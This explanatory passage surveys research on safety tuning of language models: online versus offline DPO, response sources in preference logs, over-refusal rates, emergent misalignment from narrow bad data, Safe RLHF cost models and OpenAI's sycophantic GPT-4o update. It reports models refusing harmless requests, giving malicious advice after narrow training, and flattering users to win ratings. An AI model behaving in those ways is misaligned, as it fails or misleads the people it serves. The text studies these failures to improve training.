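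Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Both methods had the same kind of penalty for departing from the reference model, so a better penalty couldn't explain the whole gap. Adding prompts to nearly triple the number of training examples barely changed the result, which suggests that the gap didn't arise because extra examples made training easier. The advantage also didn't depend on a varied log. When all the logged summaries came from the starting model, a round of online tuning still improved a model already tuned with offline DPO.

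One proposed explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the log, and online tuning then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. Offline tuning has to use the same judgments to learn the more complicated skill of writing directly, without that intermediate step. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the language model chose the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models of the language model's size.

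If this explanation is right, online tuning should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, and online tuning raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. In another, summaries were scored by their overlap with a particular human-written one, and online tuning gave no improvement. A reward model could judge well by this measure only if it had learned that human-written summary, and writing a good summary would then be as easy as judging one.

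Coverage could also explain the first test's result, because small differences can't multiply much over two words. The second test is stronger evidence for Swamy and colleagues' explanation, since its summaries weren't limited to two words. Both tests used the same summarization task and small models, so other tasks may give different results.

Even if the explanation is right, online tuning depends on how accurately the reward model scores responses unlike those in the log. Tang and colleagues found that their preference models became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the logged responses. In the example with three responses, the language model can write C during training, but the score C receives is only an estimate. If that estimate is too high, generating more responses only makes training more likely to favor C. Correcting the error requires a human judgment of C or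 of a response similar enough for the reward model to learn from.

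## Safety tuning on mixed human and model responses

The responses in a preference log may come from the model being tuned, from other models or from people. If the preferred and rejected responses come from different sources, a model can learn to tell the sources apart instead of learning which responses are safe. Too high a proportion of refusals can make a model refuse harmless questions, and a high enough proportion of bad advice on one subject can change a model's behavior on others.

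### The same prompts with seven sources of responses

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared sources on six open Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety. They then built seven preference logs from 10,000 prompts in a safety dataset and tuned each model on each log with DPO.

To measure safety, they gave every tuned model 100 requests that it should refuse. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table averages the results over the six models.

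| Preferred response | Rejected response | Harmful answers: average | Harmful answers: range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14% | 1% to 29% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 4% to 39% |
| People's choice in the original dataset | The other response in the original dataset | 26% | 4% to 41% |
| Best from a pool of 6 similar models | Worst from the same pool | 28% | 3% to 45% |
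| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 30% to 66% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 55% | 33% to 69% |
| People's choice in the original dataset | The model's own | 57% | 31% to 69% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the first, second and fourth rows. Tuning each model on its own responses led to the fewest harmful answers for all six models, though the margin was sometimes only two or three answers in 100, which could be chance. A second test with 10,000 prompts from another safety dataset gave similar results.

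The ranking depends partly on the measure. A cruder measure counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, and by that count the pool of 11 models did better on average than the model's own responses, with 36% failures against 54%. GPT-4o's scores are probably more reliable, because an answer can be safe without such a phrase.

The source of the responses made little difference to general ability. Each model's average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by at most 2 percentage points between sources. Scores on single tests varied more, and one Mistral model scored between 38% and 50% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, doing best with GPT-4o's responses. Wang, Chen and colleagues used general prompts for this comparison, so it doesn't show how the safety logs affected general ability.

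### Diversity or a giveaway

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to style. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses, a simple classifier could separate them almost perfectly from the rejected ones. The DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few training steps, yet the models remained unsafe. When the model wrote the preferred responses itself, the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped much more and the loss fell slowly.

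Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs of responses. In every pair, GPT-4o wrote the preferred response, and only that response is formal. It is also the safer response in 9,000 pairs. The rule "prefer the formal response" fits every pair, while "prefer the safer response" fits 90% of them. A model that learns the first rule may answer a harmful request in a formal style.

The paper's results don't support its title's suggestion that using more models causes the trouble. For four of the six models, the pool of 11 sources led to fewer harmful answers than the pool of 6. In the three worst logs, the source alone was enough to tell which response was preferred.

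Two of the logs provide a closer test. Both use the preferred responses that people chose in the original dataset, so those responses can't explain a difference in results between the two. Replacing the original rejected responses with the model's own raised the share of harmful answers for every model, from 26% to 57% on average.

Wrong labels might explain the tuned model's harmful answers, however. People compared the two responses in each original pair, but the altered pairs were labeled by the source of each response. The models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so a model's own response may sometimes have been the safer one, and DPO would then have taught the model to avoid it. A better experiment would take responses from two sources, have a judge label each pair, and keep a subset in which each source supplies half of the preferred responses. If the tuned model still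 gave many harmful answers, diversity itself would be a more likely cause.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried to remove telltale differences between preferred and rejected responses from a log that had led to 51% harmful answers when used for training. The harmful-answer rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, even the 9-point rise could be chance. None of the three differences seems to be the main cause, but the classifier may have combined several small differences.

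The safest models came from logs in which the classifier could separate the two responses moderately well, not from those with the most similar responses. When the classifier could hardly separate them, the responses may have differed too little in safety to teach the model anything.

### When a model's own responses are not enough

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, applied DPO to a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters that almost always complied with harmful requests. Each training pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer, both generated by the model itself. The model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

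Poor coverage can explain this. The training figures imply that the preferred refusals became about 4,900 times as likely as before. If a refusal started with a probability of one in 100 million, it would still appear only about once in 20,000 responses after training. Menezes and colleagues had more success with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses. The final model gave safe responses to 97% of 218 harmful test requests.

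Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected responses, so a response's source can't reveal its preference label, but the choice of source still matters. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, including math and translation. They then repeated the training with one safety example for every 100 task examples, taking the safety examples from one of two public datasets. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on three safety tests.

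| Safety examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random choice | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, rewritten by the model | 21.5% | 35.4% | 82.2% |
| BeaverTails, selected by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random choice | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, rewritten by the model | 12.2% | 20.7% | 39.9% |
| Aegis, selected by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

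Adding random BeaverTails examples made all three models less safe than adding none. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suspect low-quality examples are the cause. Having each model rewrite the responses in its own words helped all three models with BeaverTails but hurt them with Aegis. Rewriting in a model's own words may therefore improve poor responses but not good ones.

DataRx selects training examples whose requests the model currently handles badly. It uses the model's internal activity to measure how much more strongly the dataset's response refuses than the model's own response does, and picks the examples with the largest gap. In a simpler test, every example had the same one-sentence refusal as its response. Training on requests that a model had answered unsafely made it safer than training on requests it already refused; even a good example adds little if it repeats what the model already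 does.

### How many refusals to include

A model over-refuses when it turns down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) shows that models can learn to do this from training data in which refusals make up less than 5% of the examples. After training on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted more than 90% of harmful requests but also refused more than 20% of harmless look-alikes.

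Menezes and colleagues varied the proportion of general examples in the data from 10% to 60%, while keeping the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to legitimate requests. Refusals thus fell from 76% of the data to 34%.

| General examples | Safe responses to harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

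Over-refusal fell by more than 20 percentage points between 10% and 40%. The later ups and downs mean little, because there were only 16 harmful requests and 34 harmless ones. For example, the rise in over-refusal from 5.9% to 11.8% comes from two extra refusals.

The model in the first study often over-refused when refusals made up 5% of its data, while the model in the second rarely did when they made up 42%. The models and tests differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that the share of refusals alone isn't enough to judge a tuning set. The helpful answers to legitimate requests may have mattered more, since they show where refusing should stop. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested combinations of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples meant to reduce over-refusal, and found a good balance at 1,200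 of each.

The wording of the safety examples also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on explanations of why a request was harmful made fewer of these false refusals than models trained on refusal statements, with or without explanations. This held for every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) varied the share of safety examples in which the response first reflects on the request. As this share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model made fewer and fewer false refusals and remained as safe.

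Over-refusal can also arise without refusal statements in the training data. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) trained models without refusal examples, and over-refusal still rose as the models became safer, along the same curve as for models trained on refusals. A model can become safer just by becoming more cautious about certain words, whatever its training examples look like. Explanations may help because they connect the refusal to the harm a request could cause.

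### How much bad advice changes general behavior

Training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can also lead it to give harmful or malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, measured what share of bad training examples makes a model misaligned on unrelated questions. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. The lowest share at which they saw misalignment was 25% for subtly wrong health advice and 75% for insecure code. They warn that smaller shares may be enough in other cases.

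The researchers identified a pattern of activity inside the model that is strongest on speech by morally questionable characters. This activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model's answers did not yet show misalignment at that level. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Bad advice is easier to predict if the writer is a bad character, so training on it strengthens that character in general.

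In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, of which between 10% and 90% were wrong. They report that insecure code had almost no effect on general behavior at any share, and that wrong answers in finance, health and law had a noticeable effect only above 75%. They nevertheless conclude that 10% of incorrect data dramatically reduces safety, which contradicts these results. Even going by the results rather than the conclusion, the threshold for health advice is far above the 25% in the other study, which used the same model and amount of data.

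Studies of other models disagree as well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early usually avoided it and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Yet Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues write in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. In their tests of 8 models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates misbehaved in quite different ways.

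Diluting the bad examples with unrelated material does little to reduce misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) added ordinary conversations to bad advice on finance, medicine and sports. This reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but never removed it, and the subject of the advice affected misalignment much more.

Good examples seem to work better when they come last. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. The researchers advise developers to check the data near the end of training most carefully.

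Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that such repairs are as quick as they look. They alternated between harmful and safe training data, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the responses in both had similar lengths. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that the length difference was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues had generated themselves, not in the datasets of the studies they criticize. The criticism therefore doesn't refute the earlier repairs, but it is another case where a superficial difference between two sources affected the result.

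### Examples of recovery after a bad start

Refusals in safety data usually start at the first word. Like the robot whose log contained no examples of braking in time, a model may therefore have no examples of how to recover once a response has started badly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared models before and after safety tuning and found that the tuning had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. The models had learned to open with a refusal, but their later behavior had changed much less.

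If 2% of responses to harmful requests start badly and the model never recovers, 2% end up harmful. If it recovers four times out of five, only 0.4% do.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) adds examples of recovery from harmful answers to the training data. Each example contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a safe response. The harmful beginning varies in length, so the model sees refusals that start at many different points. The training loss leaves out the harmful part, because otherwise the model would learn to write it. A second training objective teaches the model to switch to a refusal at every position in the harmful answer. A 200-token answer then provides about 200 examples of switching instead of one.

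Later work applies the idea to models that reason in writing before they answer. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) starts the model off with flawed reasoning and lets it continue from there. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains a model to recover from its own unsafe reasoning. By the coverage argument, this should be more useful than recovering from someone else's mistakes, because a model is most likely to repeat its own. In one published example, the trained model refused from the start where the original model had complied from its first words. This suggests that practice in recovering may also prevent bad starts, though a single example is weak evidence.

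### Separate labels for harm

Most preference logs record only which response is better overall, which mixes helpfulness with harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two, and its method is the closest counterpart to a cost limit for language models. Annotators marked each response as safe or harmful, considering 14 categories of harm. For each pair, they then chose the more helpful response and, separately, the less harmful one.

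From these labels, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm. The cost model learns both from the comparisons and from the safe-or-harmful labels, which it fits with the formula

$$\mathbb P(\text{harmful}\mid x,y)=\sigma\bigl(C(x,y)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A cost of 0 means that a response is equally likely to be harmful or safe, and a cost of 2 means an 88% chance that it is harmful.

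They would have liked every response to have a cost of at most 0. Because this is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, they used an average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

The constant $d$ makes the limit stricter or looser. The limit uses the average target instead of the every-episode target, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 95 responses have a cost of −2 and five have a cost of 4, the average is −1.7. The model meets the limit with $d=1$, although 5% of its responses are probably harmful.

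Dai and colleagues enforced the limit with the Lagrangian method and applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. In each round, the current model wrote new responses for people to label. From the second round on, the team also searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model also became more helpful. The new data in each round probably contributed, so the result doesn't show what separate labels could achieve with a fixed log.

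Separate labels also made annotators more consistent. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Dai and colleagues also tried combining reward and cost with seven fixed weights, and none balanced helpfulness and harm as well as the adjustable penalty did.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the tuned model meets the safety limit, and develops a version with a probabilistic guarantee. According to the overview in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), SafeDPO, another successor to Safe RLHF, handles the constraint with DPO-style supervised learning.

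### Degrees of harm

A van's cost return counts near misses, so a cost of 4 is twice as bad as a cost of 2. The costs in Safe RLHF have no such unit. They partly reflect the model's estimate of how likely annotators are to call a response harmful, so a mild but unmistakable insult could get a higher cost than a response that might help someone commit a serious crime. Comparisons between responses should reduce this problem, but they only record which response is worse, not by how much, so zero is the only cost limit with a clear meaning.

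*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) recorded more detail. Its dataset has 265,000 questions with answers, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived and needs no outside help, moderate harm calls for professionals or the government, and severe harm affects whole groups of people and needs national or international resources. But the cost model was again trained only on the safe-or-harmful label and the comparisons, not the severity levels.

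The harm levels would be difficult to use because their classifier often assigned the wrong one. It recognized 94% of harmful answers as harmful, but it assigned the right level to only 47% of the minor cases and 64% of the severe ones. The labels are also uncertain. When *CourtGuard* (2026) relabeled part of the dataset under different rules, most of the labels that changed were for borderline answers that stated facts neutrally but could still help someone cause harm.

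OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that trains models on the helpfulness and safety of their responses, not just the intent of the request. A flat refusal gets the lowest helpfulness grade, and a refusal that explains the risks gets the next lowest. Models trained this way could also offer safe alternatives or part of the information. In a controlled comparison, they were safer than refusal-trained models on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. They were also more helpful.

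### Learning from users

A chat service's own conversations cover what people ask, which invented prompts may miss. The comparison in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* used anonymized ChatGPT conversations for this reason, though only to test the models. Training on human-written text is riskier. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave some misaligned and slightly incoherent answers after 5 to 10 training steps on harmless text of this kind.

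Users' ratings are another source of training data, but they measure whether an answer pleased someone, which may differ from whether it helped. Suppose an honest answer immediately pleases 60% of users and later helps 70%, while a flattering answer pleases 80% and helps 40%. The flattering answer would get better ratings, and collecting more ratings wouldn't change that.

This happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the full release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

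A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. OpenAI first trains a model on good responses written by people or other models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

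A change in weights can reverse a model's preference. Suppose the main signal gives the honest answer 1 point and the flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.8. The honest answer has the higher total if the ratings have less than about 71% of the weight, and the flattering answer does if they have more, even though the individual scores stay the same. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights.

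The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. But their approval was close to what the new signal rewarded, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the signal was misleading. The company's other tests also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and block a release over behavior problems even when user trials go well.

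Ratings also come only from users who choose to give them. Suppose a service has a million users and 1% of them rate one answer each, which makes 10,000 ratings. If 1,000 hostile accounts rate ten answers each, they supply half of all the ratings, although they are only 0.1% of the users. Limiting each account to one rating would reduce the hostile accounts' share to 9%, but the service would still lack the opinions of the 99% of ordinary users who never rate anything.
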